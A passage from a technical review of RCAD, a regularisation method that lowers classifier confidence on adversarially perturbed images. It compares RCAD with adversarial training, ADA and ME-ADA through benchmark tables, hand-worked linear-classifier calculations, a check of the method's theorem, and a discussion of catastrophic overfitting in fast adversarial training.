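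Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length before taking the step would remove this dependence, but neither the published formula nor the five-line function does this. The training recipe clips gradients to an L2 length of 1.0, but the stated purpose is to make the training loss converge faster, which suggests the clipping applies to the gradients that update the weights. If it applied to the input gradient instead, RCAD's step could not be longer than 0.5, less than a fifth of the length of the gradient-sign step.

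Unlike its sign, the raw gradient changes gradually with the weights, so training can account for how the perturbed input will move when the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues tried adversarial training with scaled raw gradients for this reason, but it regularised the model much less than training with the sign, perhaps because the resulting examples were easier to classify.

The best evidence that the step size matters is a sweep on CIFAR-100-2k, a subset of CIFAR-100 with 2,000 training images. Setlur and colleagues varied the step size α from 0.1 to 1.2 and found RCAD effective only above about 0.5. They report that with smaller steps the perturbed image is indistinguishable from the original. This is also evidence that the ratio of ten is not a ratio of distances. A raw-gradient step of 0.4 makes no visible change, although it is nominally eight times as large as a gradient-sign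 step of 0.05, which exceeds the usual CIFAR-10 attack limit of 8/255 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

Appearance alone also cannot explain the threshold. For a given network and image, the distance is proportional to α, so a step of 0.6 goes only one and a half times as far as a step of 0.4. The sweep covers a single dataset. The main experiments use α = 1.0 on that dataset and 0.5 on the others, which would be at the threshold if the threshold were the same for every dataset.

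### ADA and ME-ADA

The experiments compare RCAD with gradient-sign training and with two methods that perturb images over several steps and keep the original labels. Adversarial data augmentation (ADA), by Volpi and colleagues, prepares a network for inputs from sources missing from its training data, such as street scenes in unfamiliar weather. It alternates between training the network and perturbing training images, and it adds the perturbed images to the training set. Each perturbation follows the raw gradient of

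$$L(x', y) - \gamma\, c(x', x)$$

where $c$ measures how far the image has moved in the network's last hidden layer and γ sets how much that distance counts. An image may therefore change a great deal in its pixels as long as the network's internal representation stays similar. Volpi and colleagues give the example of adding colour to a greyscale picture.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, add predictive entropy to the quantity that the perturbation raises:

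$$L(x', y) + \beta H(x') - \gamma\, c(x', x)$$

ME-ADA and RCAD both raise the entropy of the network's predictions. ME-ADA does so by changing the image while the network is fixed, then trains the network to predict the original label for the changed image. RCAD uses only the loss to choose the image, then raises the entropy by changing the network's weights.

Zhao and colleagues derive the entropy term from the information bottleneck, the principle that a network should keep only the information about an input that helps to predict its label. They reason that images the network cannot compress in this way make good hard examples. The hidden layer carries at least as much information about the input as the entropy of the predicted labels across the dataset. The method then replaces this entropy with the average entropy of the individual predictions. The two can differ widely, so the case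 for the term depends mainly on its results. For example, if a network assigns ten equally common labels with complete certainty, the entropy across the dataset is 2.30 and the average entropy per prediction is 0.

ADA and ME-ADA both beat ordinary training on the task they were designed for. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested them on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Accuracy was 32.0% with ordinary training, 35.7% with ADA and 42.0% with ME-ADA. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy across four network designs was 71.0%, 75.1% and 80.5%, respectively.

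Setlur and colleagues group ADA and ME-ADA with gradient-sign training as methods with a step of about 0.05, but they also report keeping each method's original settings. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the original ME-ADA settings are 15 raw-gradient steps with a step size of 20, nominally 40 times RCAD's. These numbers aren't directly comparable either. If the code averages the loss over a batch of 128 images, for instance, each image's gradient is 128 times smaller than the gradient of that image's own loss. But Volpi and colleagues say they want larger perturbations than the imperceptible ones of adversarial training. Comparing RCAD with these two methods therefore doesn't cleanly compare a large step with a small one.

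### Accuracy on ordinary test images

Setlur and colleagues tested RCAD on six image benchmarks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny ImageNet, and subsets of CIFAR-100 with 2,000 and 10,000 training images. They trained a ResNet-18 for 200 passes through the data and kept the version with the best accuracy on validation images. They set α = 0.5 and λ = 0.02, except on the 2,000-image subset, where they used α = 1.0 and λ = 0.1. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

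| Dataset | Ordinary training | Gradient sign | ADA | ME-ADA | RCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 images | 28.5 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 images | 60.4 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100, all 50,000 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 77.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.4 | 62.4 | 66.5 | 66.9 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 93.1 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.7 |
| SVHN | 97.5 | 95.4 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.6 |

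RCAD has the highest average on every dataset, 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points above ordinary training, whereas gradient-sign training falls 1.4 to 4.0 points below it. Part of that drop may be due to the form of adversarial training used in the comparison. The formula Setlur and colleagues give has no term for unperturbed images, so if their code follows the formula, the network trains only on perturbed ones. The version by Goodfellow and colleagues gives unperturbed images half the weight.

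The gap between RCAD and ME-ADA is much smaller and less certain. On the full CIFAR-100 it is 0.2 points, or 20 of the 10,000 test images. The published 95% confidence intervals, at most ±0.12 points, reflect only the variation between training runs. At 77% accuracy, the choice of test images alone gives each figure a standard error of about 0.4 points. Some of this error cancels when the methods are compared, because they are all tested on the same images. The paper also gives RCAD's accuracy on the full CIFAR-100 as 77.3% in one table and 77.7% in another, without explaining the difference. The figures for ordinary training, gradient-sign training and ME-ADA are the same in both tables.

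Setlur and colleagues also added RCAD to four other regularisers: standard data augmentation, label smoothing, MixUp (which trains on blends of two images and their labels), and a combination of CutOut (which blanks out part of an image) and CutMix (which replaces part of an image with part of another). Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of regulariser and dataset. On the full CIFAR-100, label smoothing alone reached 77.4%, about the same as RCAD alone, but the two together reached 79.1%. If RCAD only smoothed labels on training images indirectly, adding it to label smoothing should have helped much less.

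### Small training sets

RCAD's gains are largest when there are few training images, as expected from the argument about spurious features. Setlur and colleagues trained on random subsets of CIFAR-100 and tested every network on the full test set. The bottom row uses the higher of the two figures for RCAD.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Gradient sign | ME-ADA | RCAD |
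|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 21.3 |
| 2,000 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 53.6 |
| 10,000 | 60.4 | 61.5 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 61.9 |
| 50,000 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 77.1 | 77.7 |

With 500 training images, five per class, RCAD is 2.9 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training, a relative gain of almost a quarter. With 50,000 images the gain is 1.3 points, or 0.9 using the lower figure for RCAD's accuracy. RCAD's lead over label smoothing shrinks from 1.3 points with 500 images to 0.3 with 50,000, where the lower figure would put RCAD 0.1 points behind.

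Gradient-sign training also helps with 500 images and hurts at every larger size. This fits the suggestion by Kurakin and colleagues that it helps mainly by reducing overfitting. A benefit on very small datasets is weak evidence for the mechanism that Setlur and colleagues propose, because several unrelated constraints produce such a benefit. Label smoothing, for example, gains 1.6 points with 500 images without perturbing them.

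RCAD can also use unlabelled images, because it uses the label only to choose the direction of the perturbation. For an unlabelled image, it substitutes the model's most likely label. With 2,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images and the rest unlabelled, accuracy rose from 30.4% to 33.0%. Virtual adversarial training, an established method that keeps predictions stable under small perturbations and needs no labels, reached 32.7%. With 10,000 labelled images, RCAD reached 63.0% and virtual adversarial training reached 62.8%.

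### Larger networks, regression and cost

RCAD's advantage shrinks in a much larger network. Setlur and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiments with Wide ResNet 28-10. With 2,000 training images, accuracy was 30.2% after ordinary training, 31.8% with ME-ADA and 32.3% with RCAD. With all 50,000 images, the figures were 81.2%, 81.0% and 81.4%. On the full dataset, changing the network added 4.8 points to ordinary training, and RCAD added another 0.2.

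The ImageNet result is preliminary. Setlur and colleagues continued training a pretrained ResNet-50 with either ordinary training or RCAD, using the settings from Tiny ImageNet without further tuning. Over seven runs, accuracy averaged 77.45% with ordinary training and 77.76% with RCAD. Top-five accuracy hardly differed, at 93.21% and 93.29%. They give no figure for ME-ADA because it needed more memory than their graphics cards had.

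They also tested regression, in which the model predicts a number instead of a label. The model outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the curve's probability density at the true value. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its variance, so raising the entropy means predicting a wider curve. Lower figures in the table are better.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | ME-ADA | RCAD |
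|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.85 | 3.01 | 2.60 |
| Concrete | 3.25 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Energy | 1.85 | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Wine | 0.97 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Yacht | 1.66 | 1.78 | 1.54 |

RCAD is best on four of the five datasets, although its lead over ME-ADA on Concrete is within the margin of error. On Wine, ordinary training is better by 0.12, and the 95% intervals, 0.93 to 1.01 and 1.04 to 1.14, don't overlap. So lowering confidence on perturbed inputs can worsen predictions on ordinary test data.

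RCAD takes at most 30% longer per batch than ordinary training, while ADA adds 160% to the running time and ME-ADA adds 185%. RCAD runs the network forwards and backwards a second time for every image, which should add more than 30% by a simple count of the work. Time that doesn't depend on the method, such as loading and augmenting the images, may account for the difference.

### Smoothed labels on the same perturbed images

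In one control experiment, Setlur and colleagues replaced the entropy term with label smoothing on the perturbed images. With a step size of α = 0.02, the control did clearly worse than RCAD on every benchmark. With α = 0.5, which RCAD uses on most datasets, it performed about as well as RCAD on several benchmarks and possibly better on some, so maximising entropy is not essential to the gains.

Setlur and colleagues don't find this surprising, because they regard label smoothing as a relaxed form of entropy maximisation. This description fits only when the smoothing is heavy. For ordinary label smoothing, they found it was best to take 0.2 from the original label on most datasets and 0.6 on the smallest. With 100 labels, a target smoothed by 0.2 still gives the original label 0.80, whereas the even split that maximises entropy gives it 0.01.

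The model gives the perturbed chicken picture probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.04 for chicken and 0.06 for dog. The table compares how strongly each kind of training pushes the three scores for this picture, before any weighting.

| Training on the perturbed picture | Cat | Chicken | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label | −0.90 | +0.96 | −0.06 |
| Original label smoothed by 0.2 | −0.80 | +0.76 | +0.04 |
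| Higher entropy | −0.26 | +0.11 | +0.15 |

The smoothed label produces nearly the same update as the original label. It stops raising the probability of chicken at 0.80, while the entropy update stops at one third. Smoothing lowers the probability of the original label only if that probability is still above 0.80 after the perturbation, which means the step has barely affected the model's prediction.

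If the control used a smoothing of about 0.2, it combined RCAD's large step with an update mostly in the same direction as adversarial training. Its success would then suggest that the gains come from the large step and a target below full confidence, and that lowering confidence matters less than the method's name implies. Heavier smoothing would make the control more like RCAD and weaken this conclusion.

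Setlur and colleagues say their experiments show that both differences from adversarial training, the step size and the direction of the model update, are important, and they cite their step-size sweep. The sweep varies only the step size and raises entropy in every run, so it is evidence only about step size. To isolate the effect of the update's direction, they would need a run that trains on RCAD's perturbed images with the original, unsmoothed labels, and their comparison does not include one.

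## A two-feature classifier worked by hand: how step size sets the direction of the update

The calculation below makes the missing comparison by hand, applying both updates to a linear classifier with two features after a small step and after a large one. The calculation and its results are not from a published paper, but the classifier is a two-feature version of the model in which Setlur and colleagues prove their theorem about RCAD.

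The classifier gives an input $x = (x_1, x_2)$ the score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative, and it gives +1 the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The true feature, $x_1$, predicts the label in new data, while $x_2$ is noise that the classifier has learned to use. The weights are $w = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the training input is $x = (1, 0.5)$ with the label $y = +1$. The score is 1.1, so the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.75.

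The adversarial step subtracts $\alpha y w$ from the input. Because these weights have length 1, the step moves the input a distance α and lowers its score by α:

- With α = 0.1, the input moves to (0.92, 0.44) and the score falls to 1.0.
- With α = 2, the input moves to (−0.6, −0.7) and the score falls to −0.9.

The decision boundary, where the score is 0 and the two labels are equally likely, lies in between, at α = 1.1.

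### Both updates at both points

In a linear model, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the input. If training treats the perturbed input as fixed, each update therefore changes the weights by a multiple of that input. The multiple determines how much the update raises or lowers the score. For cross-entropy loss with the label +1, the multiple is $1 - p$, which is always positive.

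For entropy, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, give the gradient with respect to the score $z_i$ of each label:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(-\log p_i - H)$$

With two labels and a single score $s$, this reduces to $-s\,p(1-p)$. The push is negative when the score is positive and positive when the score is negative, so it always moves the score towards 0. The table gives the weight changes for a learning rate of 1. (Actual training would multiply them by a small number.)

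| | α = 0.1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed input | (0.92, 0.44) | (−0.6, −0.7) |
| Probability of the original label | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Cross-entropy: push on the score | +0.27 | +0.71 |
| Cross-entropy: change in true and noise weights | +0.247, +0.118 | −0.427, −0.498 |
| The same, as a share of each weight | +31%, +20% | −53%, −83% |
| Entropy: push on the score | −0.20 | +0.18 |
| Entropy: change in true and noise weights | −0.181, −0.087 | −0.111, −0.129 |
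| The same, as a share of each weight | −23%, −14% | −14%, −22% |

Before the input crosses the boundary, cross-entropy raises both weights, while entropy maximisation, which lowers confidence, reduces both. Entropy maximisation cuts the true feature's weight by 23% but the noise weight by only 14%, so the classifier relies relatively more on noise.

Once the perturbed input crosses the decision boundary, the cross-entropy and entropy-maximisation updates both raise the probability of the original label, as with the chicken picture that the model took for a cat, but entropy maximisation stops once the two labels are equally likely. Both updates also shrink the noise weight by a larger proportion than the true feature's weight, and the cross-entropy update is almost four times as large.

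The relative change in each weight is the push times $(x_i/w_i - \alpha)$, where $x_i/w_i$ is 1.25 for the true feature and 0.83 for the noise. The difference between the two relative changes is 0.42 times the push at any step size, so a positive push favours the true feature and a negative push favours the noise. For this input, cross-entropy favours the true feature at every step size, while entropy maximisation does so only after the crossing.

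The rule also shows that the result varies between inputs. For $x = (1, 1)$, the noise feature's ratio is 1.67, larger than the true feature's 1.25, and the result reverses. A step of 2 moves this input to (−0.6, −0.2), where entropy maximisation removes a larger share of the true feature's weight than of the noise feature's. The overall effect therefore depends on the average over the training set.

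Lowering confidence can improve a deep network even without a large step, which is a reason not to read too much into the small-step result. With α = 0, the entropy term becomes the confidence penalty that Pereyra and colleagues tested on ordinary training data. In the hand-worked example, this penalty would cut the true weight by 26% and the noise weight by 17%. Yet on MNIST it gave a test error of 1.17%, against 1.28% with dropout, another regulariser. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, adding it to dropout cut the error from 7.04% to 6.77%, although it did not help once they used augmentation.

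### What happens if the updates continue

Suppose training keeps the perturbed input at (−0.6, −0.7) and repeats each update many times. Entropy maximisation ends with weights of about (0.16, −0.14), which give the perturbed input a score of 0 and the original input a score of 0.09, so the classifier still labels the original input correctly, but only just. Cross-entropy keeps raising the original label's probability on the perturbed input past 50%, and at about 52% the classifier starts to mislabel the original input. This happens because a linear classifier without a constant term can give the same label to two inputs on nearly opposite sides of the origin only if its weights are almost at right angles to both.

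Real training recomputes the perturbation as the weights change, which can make the weights swing back and forth. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a linear classifier trained on gradient-sign perturbations with the original label. In each round, the attacker moves every input by ε per feature, and the trainer then refits the weights completely. If a feature's average value for a class is no larger than ε, the attack can push that average across zero. The refitted weight then loses its old sign (a positive weight becomes negative or zero), and the next round reverses the change. With enough such features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, training never converges.

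A pure-noise feature averages zero, so any step is large enough to cause this. But Balcan and colleagues also prove that the game has an equilibrium, an attack and a classifier that neither side can improve on, and that the equilibrium classifier gives no weight to these features. The failure therefore comes from the alternating procedure. Ordinary adversarial training changes the weights only slightly before it computes a new attack, so its swings should be milder than those of a procedure that refits the weights completely.

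### When the perturbation responds to the weights

Treating the perturbed input as fixed gives the exact gradient for gradient-sign training but not for RCAD, whose step changes with the weights. If the step is $-\alpha y w$ and $y = +1$, the gradient of the perturbed input's score is $x - 2\alpha w$, whereas treating the input as fixed gives $x - \alpha w$.

This changes the numbers but not the conclusions. With α = 2, entropy maximisation now reduces the true weight by 51% and the noise weight by 59%. With α = 0.1, it reduces them by 21% and 12%. The gap between the two percentages is the same as before, because the extra term scales both weights by the same factor.

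RCAD's published formula also uses the raw gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which for this input is $-(1-p)\,y\,w$ instead of $-yw$. At the starting probability of 0.75, the input therefore moves only a quarter of α. Setting α = 2 would leave it with a score of 0.6, still on the correct side, and crossing the boundary would require α to be more than 4.4.

The gradient-sign step affects the weights more unevenly. It reduces the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, as in the logistic formula from 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to L1 weight decay, which penalizes the same sum and tends to drive small weights to zero. Because the adversarial term is inside the loss, its effect can fade once the model classifies the perturbed inputs confidently, while the effect of an ordinary L1 penalty does not. With a maxout network on MNIST, they got good results from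 adversarial training at ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%.

### The theorem for RCAD

Setlur and colleagues analyse a model with one true feature and $d$ noise features. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features follow Gaussian distributions:

$$x_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta y, \sigma_1^2), \qquad x_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_2)$$

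The true feature therefore averages β for one class and −β for the other, while the noise has the same distribution for both. In a finite training set, some noise features will still correlate with the labels by chance. The weight vector has a length of at most 1, and the best classifier is $w^* = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$, which ignores the noise.

To make the proof tractable, they change the objective in three ways. They replace cross-entropy with a margin loss, $\max(0, \gamma - y\,w \cdot x)$, which is zero for any input whose score favours the correct label by at least γ. They turn the training loss into a constraint, so that only a small share of training inputs may fall short of the margin while the entropy rises. They also replace the entropy with $\exp(-|s|)$, which, like the entropy, peaks at a score of 0 and falls off at a similar rate far from 0.

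The gradient of the margin loss is $-y w$ for inputs inside the margin, which gives the step in the hand-worked example. Beyond the margin the gradient is zero, so those inputs do not move.

The theorem's replacement for entropy, $\exp(-|s|)$, is less accurate near the boundary. At a score of 0.1, both push the score towards 0, but the replacement does so with a strength of 0.90, compared with 0.025 for the true entropy.

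Their Theorem 5.3 starts from the classifier that ordinary training produces and then applies gradient ascent to the new objective. Let $\tilde\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of all the features within a class, with largest eigenvalue $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_{op}$, smallest eigenvalue $\sigma_{\min}$ and sum of eigenvalues $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_*$. The sign $\gtrsim$ means "at least, up to a constant factor". The conditions on the step and the margin are

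$$\beta \gtrsim \alpha \gtrsim \max\big(\gamma, \lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_{op}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma + c_0\,\sigma_{\min} \ge \beta$$

for some constant $c_0$. The number of training examples must satisfy

$$n \gtrsim \frac{\beta^2 + \log(1/\delta)\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_{op} + \lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_*}{\gamma^2\,\mathrm{erfc}\big(K\alpha/\sqrt{2\sigma_{\min}}\big)^2} + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\tau^4}$$

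where $K$ is another constant and erfc, the complementary error function, measures the tail of a Gaussian and falls towards zero very quickly. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the weights after a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\tau)$ satisfy

$$|w_1| \ge \sqrt{1 - \tau^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert w_2 \rVert_2 \le \tau$$

RCAD removes nearly all the weight on noise if the classes are far enough apart, the training set is large enough and the step is neither too small nor too large. The paper focuses mostly on the lower limit on the step, but the condition $\beta \gtrsim \alpha$ also limits the step to at most roughly the class separation.

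The theorem requires α to be at least γ. Only inputs with a margin below γ move, and the step lowers their margin by α, so every input that moves crosses the decision boundary. This is the case in the hand-worked example where raising entropy also raises the probability of the original label.

The sample-size condition limits what the theorem can explain. On images, RCAD helps most when the training set is small, which is also when chance correlations between noise and labels are strongest. But the proof requires enough examples that the training-set gradient is close to the population gradient, and in the population the noise is unrelated to the label.

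### Why the noise weights shrink

The proof shows that at every step the gradient points towards a larger weight on the true feature and against the current noise weights, strongly enough to shrink the noise weights by at least a constant factor. The number of steps therefore grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Rescaling the weights to length 1 after each step gives the true feature whatever share the noise has lost.

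The following calculation, which is also not from the paper, uses a pair of inputs to show one way this can happen. The weights stay at (0.8, 0.6). The two inputs, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), both have the label +1 and differ only in their noise. The table gives the total effect of one entropy update on both, again with a learning rate of 1 and the perturbed inputs treated as fixed.

| Step | Scores after the step | Change in true weight | Change in noise weight |
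|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 1.0 and 0.4 | −0.269 (−34%) | −0.033 (−5%) |
| α = 0.8 | 0.3 and −0.3 | 0 | −0.073 (−12%) |

With α = 0.8, the two inputs are on opposite sides of the boundary, at equal distances from it. Moving both scores towards 0 means lowering one and raising the other. The true feature is the same in both inputs, so the two changes to its weight cancel. The noise feature separates the two scores, so both updates reduce its weight. With α = 0.1, both inputs stay on the same side, and the quickest way to lower both scores is to reduce the true feature's weight.

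This agrees with Setlur and colleagues' informal explanation that a large step leaves most perturbed inputs near the boundary along the true feature, so the confident predictions that remain come from noise. But the pair does not show that lowering confidence is better than training on the original label. With α = 0.8, the cross-entropy update raises the true weight by 0.36 and cuts the noise weight by 0.55, both larger improvements than lowering confidence gives.

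Setlur and colleagues took their setup from *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020), which proves a similar result for the opposite update. Chen, Wei and colleagues start with a classifier that has learned a spurious feature, then continue training it on unlabelled data in which this feature has no link with the label. Lowering the entropy of the predictions on the new data drives the weight on that feature to zero.

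Both results can hold because entropy curves differently near the boundary and far from it. Suppose noise shifts a score up or down by 1. If the score was 0, the average entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.58. If it was 3, the average entropy rises from 0.19 to 0.23. Removing noise therefore raises entropy near the boundary and lowers it far away. For small amounts of noise, the effect reverses at a score of about 1.54, or 82% confidence. RCAD raises entropy after moving inputs close to the boundary, whereas Chen and colleagues lower it on inputs that mostly lie far away. This also suggests why raising entropy after a very small step can backfire, since confident inputs then stay far from the boundary.

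### The 20-example experiment

Setlur and colleagues tested the linear case with 20 training examples, one true feature and eight noise features. They trained on the margin loss for 100 steps and then maximised the RCAD objective for another 100. Ordinary training reached at most about 70% test accuracy and left substantial weight on all but one of the noise features. Continuing ordinary training improved accuracy only on the training examples.

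With α = 0.7, RCAD moved almost all the weight to the true feature and raised test accuracy to 100%. The true feature's weight rose steadily and the noise weights fell steadily, as in the proof. With α = 0.01, RCAD made the classifier rely on noise even more than ordinary training had. Setlur and colleagues think this happened because a small step leaves the true feature in the input.

However, the printed settings do not fit the theorem. They are γ = 2.0, β = 0.5 and σ₁ = 0.1, with a variance of 1 for each noise feature. The table shows the check, which uses α = 0.7 and sets the hidden constants to 1.

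| Condition | Printed values | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Class separation at least the step, β ≥ α | 0.5 and 0.7 | No |
| Step at least the margin, α ≥ γ | 0.7 and 2.0 | No |
| Step at least the largest variance | 0.7 and 1 | No |
| Margin close to or above the separation, γ + σ_min ≥ β | 2.01 and 0.5 | Yes |
| Enough training examples | 20, against more than 10²³ | No |

Failing these checks does not strictly contradict the theorem, because its constants are unspecified. But the proof requires α ≥ γ with no hidden constant, and here α is 0.7 and γ is 2.0. The margin constraint also fails. The best classifier's score for the correct label averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a margin of 2.0 is 15 standard deviations above that average, and the classifier that RCAD finds violates the constraint on essentially every example.

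The printed value, β = 0.5, is probably correct. At that value, a classifier that weights each feature by its average agreement with the label over 20 examples would be right about 65% of the time, close to the 70% that Setlur and colleagues report. Swapping the two values would not help, because with β = 2.0 the same classifier would be right almost every time.

The success of α = 0.7 has a simpler explanation than the theorem. A classifier that uses only the true feature gives the perturbed inputs an average score of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, with little spread. Its predictions are therefore all close to even odds, which is what the objective rewards. With α = 0.01 the average is 0.49, and a classifier can get closer to even odds by using noise features that happen to vary little in the training set. The step works in this example because it is similar in size to the class separation, so the experiment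 illustrates the idea behind the theorem but doesn't test the theorem.

### A nonlinear test in 625 dimensions

Setlur and colleagues also tried a problem that no linear classifier can solve perfectly. They used the standard two moons test, in which two features place each example in one of two crescent-shaped regions, and included another 623 features that contain only noise. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every feature, including the two informative ones. They then trained a neural network with one layer of 128 hidden units on 20,000 examples.

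After 300 passes through the data, ordinary training classified every training example correctly but only 80.4% of new ones. Its decision boundary, plotted along the two true features, separated the crescents poorly. RCAD's boundary followed their shape more closely as training went on. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for this dataset, a noisier version and a version with 1,000 features.

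| Training method | 625 features, noise 0.10 | 625 features, noise 0.75 | 1,000 features, noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.4 | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| Gradient sign | 78.8 | 77.9 | 72.0 |
| ME-ADA | 90.9 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| RCAD | 94.9 | 89.6 | 87.1 |

RCAD is the most accurate in all three versions. It beats ordinary training by 11.8 to 14.5 percentage points, a far larger lead than on any image benchmark. This is good evidence that RCAD can suppress irrelevant features in a nonlinear model. The figures have no confidence intervals, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent ranking.

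The evidence that lowering confidence in particular helps is weaker. ME-ADA trains on perturbed inputs with their original labels, and in the first version it achieves 10.5 of RCAD's 14.5-point gain. Gradient-sign training also keeps the original labels but does no better than ordinary training, so how a method perturbs the inputs matters a great deal. RCAD and ME-ADA differ in both the perturbation and the update, so the remaining four points could come from either.

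### Cases outside the theory

**Deep networks.** In a linear model, the weights determine the adversarial direction, which is the same for every input apart from its sign. In a deep network, the direction changes from input to input, and a large step can reach a region where the gradient from the starting point is no longer accurate. Setlur and colleagues suggest, as future work, extending the proof through the neural tangent kernel, which approximates the training of a very wide network as that of a linear model. The two-moons network is nonlinear, but it has only one hidden layer, and its true and noise features are separate coordinates, unlike those of a photograph.

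**An untrained starting point.** The theorem applies only to a classifier that has already learned part of the true feature. If its test error is at most ρ, Setlur and colleagues show that

$$w_1 \ge \frac{\mathrm{erfc}^{-1}(2\rho)\,\sqrt{2\sigma_{\min}}}{\beta}$$

With the printed values and an error of 30%, this guarantees a true weight of only 0.10. Without any training, the adversarial direction may contain more of the true feature and less of the noise, so RCAD could unlearn the true feature. The published recipe for the image benchmarks does not begin with ordinary training, so those networks start outside the theorem's conditions.

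Chen and colleagues found that the effect of their update, which is the opposite of RCAD's, depends on the starting classifier. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label in 95% of the training images but had no link with it in the new, unlabelled data. Further training on the new data raised accuracy from 82% to 91%. When colour matched the label in 97% of the training images, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%. This shows that an entropy-based update can reinforce a spurious feature if the classifier depends on it too much at the start, although the experiment did not test RCAD itself.

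The theorem assumes that every feature except one is useless. Balcan and colleagues study data in which one strong feature is usually right and many weak features are each only slightly informative but together can predict the label very accurately. Suppose each weak feature averages 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. One weak feature gives the right label 54% of the time, and the sum of 400 gives it 97.7%. If the strong feature is right 90% of the time, a classifier that uses only that feature is almost eight percentage points less accurate than one that sums the weak features.

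RCAD's update may not distinguish such features from noise. In the pair of inputs above, the noise weight fell because the feature varied between the inputs, regardless of its link with the label. More generally, when features are independent and Gaussian and the perturbed scores average 0, the entropy update shrinks each weight by a fraction proportional to the feature's variance, however well the feature predicts the label. A weak but useful feature therefore loses the same fraction of its weight as pure noise with the same variance. If the step moves the average score past the boundary, features that agree with the label lose less, but the difference is small for a weak feature.

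## Adversarial training with larger steps and the original label

Raising only the step size ε moves each training input further while still training the network to give it the original label. This usually makes the network worse, sometimes within a few hundred training updates. The methods that cope with larger perturbations also change something else, such as the amount of random noise, the starting weights, the target or the point where the attack stops.

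### How catastrophic overfitting happens

A single step reliably finds a damaging input only if the loss keeps rising along the way, and a longer step leaves more room for the loss to bend. Catastrophic overfitting develops as follows:

1. Early in training, the loss around each image is nearly linear. Single-step and multi-step attacks find similar inputs, and accuracy is similar under both.
2. Training lowers the loss at the point where the single step lands. One way to achieve this is a loss that rises close to the image and falls again before distance ε.
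3. The single step now jumps over the damaging inputs and lands on one that the network classifies easily. The training loss stays low, so training does nothing to remove the bump.
4. A multi-step attack moves in shorter steps and still finds the damaging inputs. Accuracy under it drops to almost zero.

The end state is the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) showed the bump by attacking a collapsed network with single steps of different lengths. The network had trained with a step of 8/255. Its accuracy fell sharply under a step of 2/255 but stayed high under one of 6/255, which they call "epsilon overfitting".

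Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. The table compares the last weights saved before catastrophic overfitting with the next saved set.

| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
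| Cosine similarity of the training attack and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Clean accuracy rose because the training attack had become harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images. The cosine similarity began to fall 200 to 300 batches before the accuracy did, but checking only once per epoch (one pass through the data) would miss this warning. A weak multi-step attack also did not reveal the collapse, since accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 appeared to rise to 86%.

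With larger steps, accuracy can be far higher under a single-step attack than under a multi-step one. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network at 16/255 with a random start before each gradient-sign step. The trained network had 76.6% accuracy under the single-step attack and 0.0% under 10-step PGD.

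### Random starts and stronger noise

Random-start FGSM (RS-FGSM), which Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed in 2020, adds noise η to the image before computing the gradient. The noise for each pixel is uniform between −ε and ε. The method then clips the total change back to the limit:

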